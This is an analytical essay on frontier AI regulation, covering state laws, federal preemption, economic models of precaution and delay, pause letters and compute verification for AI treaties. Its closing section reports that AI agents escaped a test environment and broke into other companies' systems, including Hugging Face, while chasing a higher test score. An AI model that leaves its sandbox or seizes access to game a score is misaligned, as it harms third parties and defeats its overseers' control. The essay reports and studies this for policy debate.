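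The defenders' claims about cost also need checking. Senator Wiener's office said in a press release that SB 1047 "codifies commitments" the largest companies had already made. If they were keeping those commitments, the law would have cost them little and changed little. CSIS cites evidence that many were not. One project that graded companies on the safety promises they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul gave Anthropic a B-minus and the other leading developers C or worse. A binding rule would cost those developers real money, but it would also do more good.

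Bengio and colleagues added that safety checks would strengthen the public confidence that AI companies need. They cited the example of Boeing, where looser oversight had hurt both the public and the industry. Their argument may well hold for hospitals and banks, which have to answer for the mistakes of the systems they buy. It is less clearly true of the general public, who took up generative AI quickly despite worrying about it. There is about as little direct evidence that rules speed up adoption as there is that frontier laws slow it down.

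### The objection to anticipating harm

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier AI. Their draft report recommended "anticipatory governance", which means acting on risks before they have fully appeared. The Internet Governance Project, a group of policy scholars at Georgia Tech, criticised the draft, arguing that nobody can foresee how a transformative technology will fit into society. It said that choices made in ignorance constrain later ones, so we have to respond to problems as they arise. The group accepted anticipating no more than "three or four years" ahead.

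The draft claimed that people missed a chance to secure the internet in its early years, and that foresight could have prevented the Morris worm, a program that disabled many connected computers in 1988. The Internet Governance Project replied that in 1975 there was no internet protocol and hardly any personal computers, so a regulator would have guessed wrong about most of the later problems. Governments backed an official set of networking standards, OSI, but it lost to the protocols that engineers had built and tested. Central control of early networks would probably also have protected the telephone monopolies of the time.

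This is a good argument against designing rules for the society of 2050, but the laws on frontier models require much less foresight. A developer that tests whether a finished model can break into computers is examining something that already exists, and SB 53 requires it to publish the results. Even the shutdown rule in SB 1047 would have applied to models that companies were about to train, well within three or four years.

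The Internet Governance Project also wrote that there was no evidence that frontier models had been a "game-changer" in areas such as malware, and that rules should govern particular uses, such as flight control. The first claim was easier to defend in 2025 than after Mythos. Regulating by use makes sense for aircraft, which already have a regulator. But computer intrusion is not a regulated product, so it is unclear which sector's rules would cover a general model that is good at it.

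It objected to warnings and legal limits, but it praised the draft for proposing to protect independent researchers who look for flaws in AI models, since companies' terms of service often forbid such work. Although the group complains of "doomer fears," it supported this proposal to restrict companies in order to help safety research.

### One national rule

Congress rejected Thierer's moratorium in 2025. A ten-year ban on state AI laws passed a House committee, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC's director, Alan Butler, objects that a president has no authority to cancel state laws.

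Even if each state law is harmless, there is a reasonable case for one national rule, because fifty sets of definitions cost more to follow than one and add no safety if they all require the same thing. For frontier AI laws, the extra cost is modest so far, because the laws are similar and a company can usually follow the strictest one everywhere. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours, as New York requires, also meets California's ordinary 15-day deadline. That would change if two states imposed incompatible requirements.

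Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House bill drafted in June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The version they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. It would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who debated Schruers in December, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors of both parties want the federal government to handle nationwide risks and the states to regulate how people use AI.

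After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Trahan began to rewrite the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Such a federal minimum would protect the public in states without a law, but companies would still face rules that differ by state, which was ITIF and CCIA's main complaint.

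CSIS has looked for a middle course since 2023, when Michael Frank's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* argued that even a small risk of extinction deserves attention, citing the $150 million a year that NASA spends on tracking dangerous asteroids. Frank also warned against rules that shield established companies from competition, and suggested starting with the gravest risks to avoid over-regulation. CSIS's 2026 report treats the states as test beds. The strictest bills failed, and the ones that became law mostly require companies to write, publish and follow a safety plan. CSIS recommends that Congress learn from these laws before replacing them, but doubts that they are enough, because they are the least that everyone involved could accept.

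## The 2025 economic argument against precaution

Hardly anyone has measured what laws on frontier models cost, so critics of precaution also argue from economic theory. The American Enterprise Institute's *How to Avoid Dystopian Bias When Regulating AI* (2025) disputes the common view that it is better to restrict AI now than to risk "existential catastrophe from killer robots later". It argues that dystopian media make this view seem sensible, and warns that, according to new economic research, the view "could prove disastrously wrong".

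The research is *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), a paper by Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto. It uses a mathematical model to compare bans, taxes and liability as ways of dealing with a new technology that may do harm. Gans published the final version in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2025. AEI attacks legal limits on AI and the fears that lead to them. Gans also writes about legal limits, but one part of his paper makes a good case for safety research.

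### Two technologies of unknown danger

Gans imagines two versions of a new technology, A and B, that compete for the same uses, as petrol and electric cars did at the start of the twentieth century. Some industries are better suited to A and others to B. In each of two periods, scientists choose which version to work on, and each success adds the same amount to that version's value. Either version may harm outsiders, and companies ignore this harm unless a law makes them pay for it. At first nobody knows whether either version is harmful, but the probability is the same for both and no higher than one half.

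In his main case, Gans assumes that any harm is larger than the value of one improvement but smaller than the value of two. If each improvement is worth 10 and the harm is 15, a harmful version leaves society worse off by 5 after one improvement, so people should stop using it. After two improvements, which are worth 20 together, it leaves society better off by 5.

People discover the harm only by using the technology. If μ is the probability that a version is harmful and I is the share of industries that use it in the first period without any sign of trouble, the probability falls to

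μ′ = μ(1 − I) / [μ(1 − I) + (1 − μ)].

For example, if μ is 20 percent and half of all industries use the version without trouble, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 11 percent. If every industry uses it without trouble, the probability falls to zero. If none uses it, the probability stays at 20 percent, so a regulator who keeps a technology out of use will never learn whether it was dangerous.

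Gans's most surprising result is that scientists should sometimes keep working on a version that has turned out to be harmful, instead of switching to the other one. The industries suited to A would gain little from B, so it can be better to improve A until its benefits exceed its harm. Gans calls this doubling down. In the example with 10 and 15, suppose that scientists have so far improved only A and that it has turned out to be harmful. Most of them should still work on A if there is more than a one in three chance that the untried B is harmful too.

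Gans then ranks four policies that a government might adopt once it knows that a version is harmful:

- A ban on research is the worst, because companies go on using the harmful version while nobody improves it.
- A ban on use is better, but it also keeps people from using an improved version whose benefits would exceed its harm.
- A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use. In the example, companies would refuse to pay a tax of 15 for a version worth 10, but they would pay it for one worth 20.
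- Liability, which makes companies pay after harm occurs, does at least as well as the tax. It also makes companies more careful with a version that might be harmful, whereas the tax applies only to a version that people already know to be harmful.

This ranking gives some support to Thierer, who told Congress that existing laws on defective products would deal with harm from AI. But Gans assumes that the law holds both the developer and the user of a technology responsible, and notes that real courts may hold only one responsible.

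### Does the model apply to extinction?

AEI is right that Gans advises policymakers to be "cautious" about heavy restrictions in advance and to prefer policies that can adjust as people learn more. But AEI opens with existential catastrophe, which is far outside his main case. If the harm in the example is 25 instead of 15, even a version that scientists have improved twice does more harm than good. Gans writes that harm on this scale strengthens the case for banning the technology or research on it. The paper therefore gives no reason to think that precaution against extinction would be a disastrous mistake.

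Using the ranking against precaution of any kind is also a problem, because the precautionary principle is about acting before harm is proved. In Gans's comparison, the government acts only after people have used the technology and found it harmful. He mentions in a footnote that a government might ban an untried version when the other version has proved safe, and that this may be worthwhile if the harm is likely or large, but he then sets the idea aside.

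The model's assumptions also favour permission in the first period. The harm is 15 and its probability is at most one half, so the expected harm is at most 7.5, and trying a version worth 10 always makes sense. Gans briefly relaxes this assumption and finds that using a technology at an expected loss can be worthwhile to learn about it, if the probability of harm is not too high. That is reasonable for a harm that people can observe and then stop.

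Liability is a weaker deterrent when the harm is larger than a company can pay for. Suppose a company would gain $1 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, its expected payment is only $500 million, so it can still expect to profit from the release. Bullock (2026) mentions Gabriel Weil's proposal to require AI companies to carry insurance and sometimes pay punitive damages. That could help with a cyberattack, but after human extinction there would be nobody to sue or compensate.

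Near the end of the paper, Gans finds that if researchers can discover harm before anyone uses the technology, there may be a reason to delay adoption and prioritize research that looks for harms. This is an economic argument for AI safety research, because a laboratory that finds a dangerous flaw in a model gives regulators information they could otherwise get only from an accident.

### What delay costs

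The opportunity-cost argument does not depend on Gans's model. If a new medicine kills a hundred patients, newspapers report it and officials lose their jobs, but if a thousand die because a medicine arrived two years late, their families don't know that anyone is to blame. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore delay medicines for too long. The American Enterprise Institute has also said that "AI doomers" have a "negativity bias" that makes them overlook the downsides of a pause.

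About 60 million people die every year. If AI eventually enabled doctors to prevent 5 percent of those deaths, each year of delay in developing it would lead to 3 million more deaths, over twice the number of people who die on the roads in a year. Delay would also postpone later discoveries that build on the first ones, and the economic growth that lifts people out of poverty.

Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that markets usually reward innovation too little even without regulation. An inventor pays the whole cost of an experiment, but competitors copy the result and customers keep much of the benefit. Bryan and Teodoridis argue that very strong rules would worsen this underinvestment and reduce experimentation.

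Nuclear power is the critics' best historical example. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) write that regulation made nuclear energy too expensive, and that the resulting air pollution has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. Those victims can't be identified, so their deaths are less visible than the accident at Three Mile Island.

Defenders of precaution should accept that these losses are real, but they can reply that a particular rule delays only the benefits that depend on the models it holds back. A hospital can keep using its current models while a developer spends six months testing a new one, and many medical tools don't need the most capable models. The loss from a rule may therefore be much smaller than the value of AI as a whole.

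### A simple test

Someone who takes both extinction and lost cures seriously can compare them. Delay is worthwhile if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c × T,

where p₀ is the probability of a catastrophe without the delay, p₁ is the probability with it, L is the loss from a catastrophe, c is the cost of each year of delay, and T is the number of years.

The following numbers are invented. A catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and its probability without a delay is 5 percent. A two-year delay would cause 3 million deaths a year, or 6 million in all. Only the probability after the delay varies in the table.

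| Probability of catastrophe after the delay | Expected lives saved | Lives lost to the delay | Is the delay worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 80 million | 6 million | Yes |
| 4.9% | 8 million | 6 million | Yes |
| 4.925% | 6 million | 6 million | Break-even |
| 4.95% | 4 million | 6 million | No |
| 5% | 0 | 6 million | No |

By this test, the delay is no longer worthwhile if it reduces the probability of extinction by less than 0.075 percentage points. The threshold would be the same if the initial probability were 50 percent, because the test depends on how much the delay lowers the probability, not on how high it was to begin with. People who argue for delay because extinction is likely therefore also need to explain what would make AI safer by the end of the delay. If nobody uses the two years to solve the safety problem, the delay may lead to 6 million deaths without preventing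 any.

The size of the catastrophe matters just as much. If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people instead of 8 billion, the delay would have to lower its probability by 60 percentage points, which is impossible if the probability is only 5 percent. The opportunity-cost argument is therefore strong against precaution over ordinary harms and much weaker against precaution over extinction.

Delay can also raise the probability of catastrophe. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would reduce the long-term risk, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research. They add that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If these effects are large enough, p₁ is higher than p₀, and the delay makes people less safe as well as poorer. But the table includes only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about later generations should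 put a higher value on preventing extinction.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Much of what people hope to get from AI is money, which is harder to weigh against extinction than lost lives are. The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied this problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk that everyone dies. Society chooses how many years to use AI, then stops for good and keeps the higher standard of living.

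If another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent and exposes everyone to a 1 percent risk of death, it is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption (10 percent divided by 1 percent). Jones puts that value at about six times today, so society should start using AI. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, so the ratio rises, and society should stop when it reaches ten.

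How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which economists often write as γ (gamma). It measures how quickly extra money loses value as a person gets richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income does as much good for a rich person as for a poor one. If γ is 2 or 3, doubling income does much less good for the rich person.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
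|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

Economists disagree about the value of γ, and the acceptable risk changes greatly with it. When γ is 1, society should accept a one in three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth. When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would raise people's well-being by only a sixth on the same figures, so nobody should accept more than a one in seven chance of extinction to get it.

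The yearly risk matters too. If it is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, society should stop when a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. A year of life is already worth six times a year's consumption, so society should never start, whichever of the three values of γ is correct.

Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI would also make them live longer, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra money does. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, or another 80 with AI, would break even at a 50 percent chance of immediate death if she cared only about her own expected years of life. This is the most selfish version of the calculation, since it ignores everyone not yet born. But it shows that possible cures are a much better argument for taking risks with AI than higher incomes are.

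In Jones's simple example, people know the yearly risk from the start, so they learn nothing by using AI. Thirty safe years do not make the next year look any safer. They also cannot recover from the harm, which is extinction.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on gradual adoption

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, do allow for learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, society has an old technology and a new one that is more productive but could cause a disaster. Gans says that people in this model, unlike in his own, can learn about the danger without adopting the new technology. A disaster is also partly irreversible, because some industries that have adopted the new technology may be unable to switch back.

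To illustrate this kind of learning with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a real danger would have a 30 percent chance of being discovered in any given year. After five years without such a discovery, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 4 percent. An industry that waited those five years can adopt it with much less risk of being stuck with a disaster.

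Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as people become more confident that it is safe. They also find that if the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage and learning about the danger first is therefore more valuable. Most people would expect the opposite, since faster growth also means that each year of delay gives up more output. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. A uniform tax on all industries helps but is generally not enough to correct this.

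The three models differ mainly in what they assume about learning and about whether people can undo a mistake.

| Model | How people learn about the danger | Can they undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Gans | By using the technology | They can stop using it |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | As time passes, even without adopting it | Only partly |
| Jones | They know the risk from the start and learn nothing more | No |

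AI developers learn both from use, as Gans assumes, and before release, as Acemoglu and Lensman describe. The hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests, and its failures appeared only in use. But developers have also discovered dangerous abilities by testing models before release. Those discoveries required someone to run the tests, so the learning that Acemoglu and Lensman take for granted does not happen just because time passes.

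Gans accepts that irreversibility can change the value of learning about harm, but leaves the subject to later work. A policymaker who reads only his paper would therefore miss the main economic reason for going slowly.

### Objections to precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. A program that reads X-rays might miss a tumour, so the strong principle forbids hospitals from using it. But a ban might leave undetected a tumour that the program would have found, so the principle forbids the ban too. People think the principle gives an answer only because they look at the risks on one side.

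This objection defeats the strong version of the principle. It does not apply to the weak version, which says only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, or to versions that weigh the costs of both regulating and not regulating. Winter and Bullock note that the European Union endorses a version that weighs both, and that its code of practice for general-purpose AI follows it. Sunstein himself supports a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, so his argument is not a reason to ignore the risk of extinction.

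Replacing the strong principle with a calculation creates a different problem, because nobody can measure the inputs. *AI Ethics*, an essay on the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped, describes the benefits of AI as large but unknown, and its harms as equally uncertain and "potentially apocalyptic". In the simple test, the verdict changed when the probability after the delay rose from 4.9 to 4.95 percent. No survey of researchers is precise enough to distinguish those numbers. The surveys also collect estimates of how likely extinction is, but the test depends on how much a particular delay would change that likelihood.

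The critics of precaution have the same difficulty, because their estimate of the lives that AI would save is also a forecast about technology that does not exist yet. Winter and Bullock conclude that people may have to rely on rough rules, and they prefer the rule that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. They admit that this is almost as rough as the rule they reject.

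### Objections to waiting for evidence

Some critics would respond to the uncertainty by waiting. Townhall's *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* (2026) quotes Mani Basharzad, a research associate at the Institute of Economic Affairs: "We should do nothing about AI." This is a blunter form of ITIF's innovation principle. The International Center for Law & Economics makes a more careful case for what it calls "strategic forbearance", arguing that a government that holds back now keeps the option of writing a better rule later, when it knows more.

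Waiting is a sensible policy for job losses from AI, the danger that Townhall mainly discusses. These losses appear in official statistics, usually build up over months or years, and leave a government time to help the people affected. Many predictions of mass unemployment have also been wrong.

But waiting for evidence works only if people can recover from the event that provides it. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes the 1954 American test of a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons, but it reached 15. The fallout killed a disputed number of people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. The designers learned from their mistake and could correct their calculations before the next test, which would have been impossible if the mistake had ended human life.

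Nobody knows whether the first serious failure of a very capable AI would be like the bomb test or like an extinction. Less serious failures may well come first and give governments time to react. Anyone who wants to wait is relying on getting that warning and on the government being able to act on it.

### Preparing before restricting

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, have proposed "radical optionality", in which a government would avoid overregulating AI in the short term while rapidly building the expertise, information and legal powers it would need to regulate well. The idea resembles the unheeded suggestion in 1976 to stockpile the swine flu vaccine.

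Winter and Bullock base their case on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that, within ten years, somebody will develop AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it.
3. A technology that important to national security will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology arrives.

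The fourth assumption is the best answer to people who would wait for evidence. If an agency needs three years to hire experts and set up secure ways to handle company secrets, and the warning comes one year before the danger, a government that waits for the warning will be two years late. It may also rush out a bad law, which companies should fear as much as anyone.

Bullock gives priority to cheap ways of gathering information, such as whistleblower protection and a duty for companies to report what they know about risks. He also wants governments to hire better technical staff, and notes that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart. The burden of reporting can be small. Under a rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to email the government every few months, according to Winter and Bullock. The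 companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea.

They also want agencies, rather than legislators, to define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition more quickly. A fixed threshold such as SB 1047's $100 million can soon be out of date. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. But an agency could later extend the law to small companies that legislators had meant to leave alone.

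In the simple test, most of these measures lead to almost no lost cures, because they do not delay any model. They do cost public money, and in an April 2026 draft of the essay, Winter and Bullock write that governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount" of it. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of some benefit would make a measure worth its cost. That goes too far, because a 5 percent chance of a tiny benefit does not justify a huge expense, and the money could have paid for vaccines or for safety research with better prospects.

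Libertarians have a different worry, which Bullock describes as giving the government a hammer and trusting it not to start "hallucinating nails". He admits he cannot rule out abuse, but replies that companies may still be better off with a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action. A commenter on his article doubted that the United States could build one now, because the Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which has acted as the main technology regulator.

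People who want strict limits now will think radical optionality does too little. Bullock answers that they should still prefer it to the status quo. That seems right unless politicians use the new agencies as an excuse to put off stronger laws.

At some point a government has to decide whether to use the powers it has built up. Winter and Bullock suggest conditional rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. A law might, for example, require stricter security once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Legislators could agree on such a rule even if they disagreed about whether any model will reach that point. But they would need a reliable test for that capability, which safety researchers would have to develop before the first such model was ready for release.

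## Calls to slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

In their December 2015 reply to ITIF, Russell and Tegmark wrote that the goal of their movement was "not to slow down AI research" but to make sure it could continue. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tegmark leads, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training its most powerful models for at least six months. Russell advised on the text and signed it. Soares, who had told the ITIF panel that he was not asking anyone to stop working on AI, also signed it.

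ITIF defines a Luddite as someone who seeks to hold back new technologies. That definition did not fit Russell in 2015, but a critic could fairly apply it to him in 2023.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key developers. If the companies did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed, including Bengio, Musk and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

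The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the pause would be narrow. Nobody would have to withdraw a product, and research on smaller models could continue. The letter also called for public funding of technical safety research, which a legislator could support while rejecting the moratorium.

But the letter set a very high standard of proof. Its signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", under safety rules that would make those systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is close to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which would stop progress if it were applied permanently. Bloomberg Opinion's editors, whom Thierer quoted on the blog Technology Liberation Front, called it "a formula for outright stagnation".

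Bloomberg's editors thought a six-month pause would do little harm in itself, but they expected it to grow into "a more generalized opposition to progress". FLI had admitted that the work it wanted done would take longer than six months, which raised the question of what would happen after the pause. In October 2025 FLI published a second statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 800 prominent people signed, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000 signatories. The editors were right that the demand would grow, although a ban on superintelligence would not affect most AI development.

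Scientists in other fields have paused research and later resumed it. FLI's example is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Biologists had stopped some of these experiments because they feared making a dangerous microbe. At Asilomar they agreed on safety rules and went back to work, and the biotechnology company Genentech opened the next year. But the biologists of 1975 were a small group who were funded mostly by public grants and had no products to sell. AI companies had far more to lose by stopping, and no leading developer stopped in 2023.

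### From "not to slow" to "slow"

Critics can read this history as evidence that restraint was the goal all along. In 2015, ITIF suspected that talk of catastrophe would lead to demands for restraint. Russell and Tegmark denied that this was the goal, but just over seven years later they asked governments to step in if companies would not stop. A legislator who had relied on the denial might feel misled and expect today's modest request to become a larger one.

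The other reading is that the same reasoning was applied to a new forecast. Russell and Tegmark had argued that the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer, so researchers should start early. If answering them takes 30 years and dangerous AI is 60 years away, starting early is enough. If dangerous AI is only 10 years away, people have to find the answers faster, slow the technology or accept the risk. Someone can therefore oppose slowing AI in the first case and support it in the second after changing only their estimate of when dangerous AI will arrive.

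Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved forward to 2047.

The second reading is more convincing if the 2015 reasons were sincere. They probably were, because Russell and Tegmark published them years before anyone had a model worth pausing. The critics still deserve credit for predicting the demand. The letter also has a weakness by the same arithmetic, since six months closes very little of a 20-year gap. The pause made sense only as a way to start something longer, which is roughly how FLI defended it.

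Not all safety researchers agreed with the demand. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) cites Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2022 that "Don't build powerful AI systems" was not a realistic starting point for global coordination.

### R Street's case against a pause

Thierer first answered the letter in April 2023, in an essay with Brent Orrell of AEI and Chris Meserole of Brookings. They wrote that the pause people needed most was "one on dystopian AI thinking", and that civil rights law, consumer protection and product recalls already covered AI. On his blog, Thierer added that the technopanic over AI was growing faster than any he had seen in 31 years of working on technology policy.

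His R Street study followed in June. In it, he mainly attacks legal limits, especially global ones. He does not attack safety research, and he calls demands for AI "safety by design" sensible.

#### Rivals and compliance

Thierer expects governments to refuse a pause or to cheat on it. The Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq all broke the Biological Weapons Convention. More than 30 states, including the United States, China and Russia, stayed out of the 1997 treaty against landmines. The British government announced £900 million for AI computing in the same month as the pause letter. A country that stops while an adversary continues may also replace one danger with another, which Thierer calls "risk substitution".

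Arms control has a mixed record. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and, as Thierer himself notes, no real enforcement. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's sites, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in about three years. The treaty lasted three decades before collapsing in 2019, after Washington accused Russia of cheating. Thierer also reports that the world's stock of nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000. He suspects that the cost of the weapons may explain much of this success, but countries had built the 63,000 despite that cost.

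Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the first developer.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The developer slows down | 3 | 0 |
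| The developer races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer gets 1 more by racing than by slowing down. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down.

Inspection can change this. If inspectors catch a secret racer with probability p, and the penalty costs the racer F, then racing gains 1 but loses pF on average. Slowing down is the better choice if

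p × F > 1.

To deter cheating, inspectors need to catch more than half of the cheats if the penalty is twice the gain from cheating, or more than a fifth if it is five times the gain. Compliance therefore does not depend on trust or perfect inspection. No court can fine a great power, but other countries can penalize it by cutting off its supply of chips or resuming their own training.

Thierer's objection is decisive against a pause that relies on promises or a pause by one country, but much weaker against an agreement with inspectors. No such agreement exists, however, and he was right in 2023 that governments would not accept one.

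#### Control of computing power

Thierer doubts that inspectors would have anything suitable to inspect, because computer code is intangible. He cites a 2016 article for the claim that people can do AI research at home on ordinary computers. He also quotes John Villasenor of Brookings, who contrasts AI with nuclear weapons because data and computing power are "readily accessible", unlike uranium.

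This is true of small models, but the letter was about the largest ones. A good data-centre chip of 2023 performed very roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second when training a model. At that rate, one chip would take about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips and tens of megawatts of electricity. Few companies can make such chips. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022, as Thierer reports, so governments already control computing power to some extent.

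Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to verify rules on large training runs:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps records of the training, which let an inspector check that the declared run really produced the snapshot.
3. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can collect a large secret stock.

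The scheme leaves home computers alone and is meant to keep the developer's model and data confidential. Inspectors also don't have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run uses a share f of the registered chips, a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the run uses 2 percent of the chips, a sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The calculation fails if the cheat uses unregistered chips, which is why the third step matters so much.

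Thierer's footnotes also cite Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty need not be harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation would be considerable, since someone would have to develop secure inspection methods and start using them before a crisis.

Even a good verification system would weaken over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a training run that once took 32,000 chips would take about 1,000 after five years. The smaller run would be much easier to hide. Inspectors would also struggle to monitor AI systems that do AI research, because such work can consist of many small experiments. They would have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. Verification could probably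 support a pause of some years on the largest training runs, but nobody has shown that it could support a permanent ban.

#### A global regulator

Thierer's last objection is to the enforcers. He is responding to Nick Bostrom, who has suggested that extremely dangerous technologies might require worldwide surveillance. Thierer argues that such surveillance could lead to repressive control of speech and movement, and might also frighten scientists away from useful research. He quotes a writer who calls global totalitarianism "its own existential risk". He also doubts that the United Nations could run such a system, since it let North Korea preside over its disarmament conference in 2022.

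A summary on Technology Liberation Front cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would probably end within the century unless a single government held all the major weapons. No world government formed, and humanity survived.

This is a convincing argument against world government. But the world survived the Cold War partly because governments signed nuclear treaties, sent inspectors and set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. Thierer praises that direct line and wants governments to consider something similar for AI.

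He would even accept an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which he describes as a setter of standards, though it also inspects nuclear sites. Its inspectors found two of his examples of failure, the uranium that went missing in Libya and the traces of nearly weapons-grade material in Iran. Although they could not make Iran obey, they could tell other governments what was there.

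Without inspectors, governments have to depend on spies and sabotage. Thierer discusses Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment and that experts attribute to the United States and Israel. He fears it could become a model for attacks on other countries' AI, which is a good reason to want inspections.

His fear of surveillance becomes more serious as training gets cheaper. Counting chips in a few dozen giant data centres does not threaten anyone's privacy, but a regulator who wanted to stop a training run on 100 chips would have to watch universities and small firms. A longer pause would therefore need more intrusive enforcement.

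#### Pausing after a failed test

The 2023 letter called for a pause on training models above a certain size, whether or not anyone had found a danger. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, instead proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify other developers, who would pause similar work until there were adequate safeguards.

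The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample is small, and the word "sufficiently" makes the statement easy to agree with. But pausing on this condition partly answers Thierer's complaint about acting on anticipated problems, because developers would stop only after a test had found such capabilities. Safety research would have to supply those tests.

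### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios, the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests.

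The incident is good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably confine their own agents, though it does not show that AI will escape human control for good. OpenAI had not set out to attack Hugging Face. The agents were pursuing a score, much as the robot in the off-switch example pursues coffee, and this took them into other people's property. Atkinson had compared AI systems to shovels and tractors, but those tools do not pursue goals in this way. The incident also gives critics of regulation some support, because the victim's ordinary security worked, the police already had a report, and the law already forbids breaking into computers.

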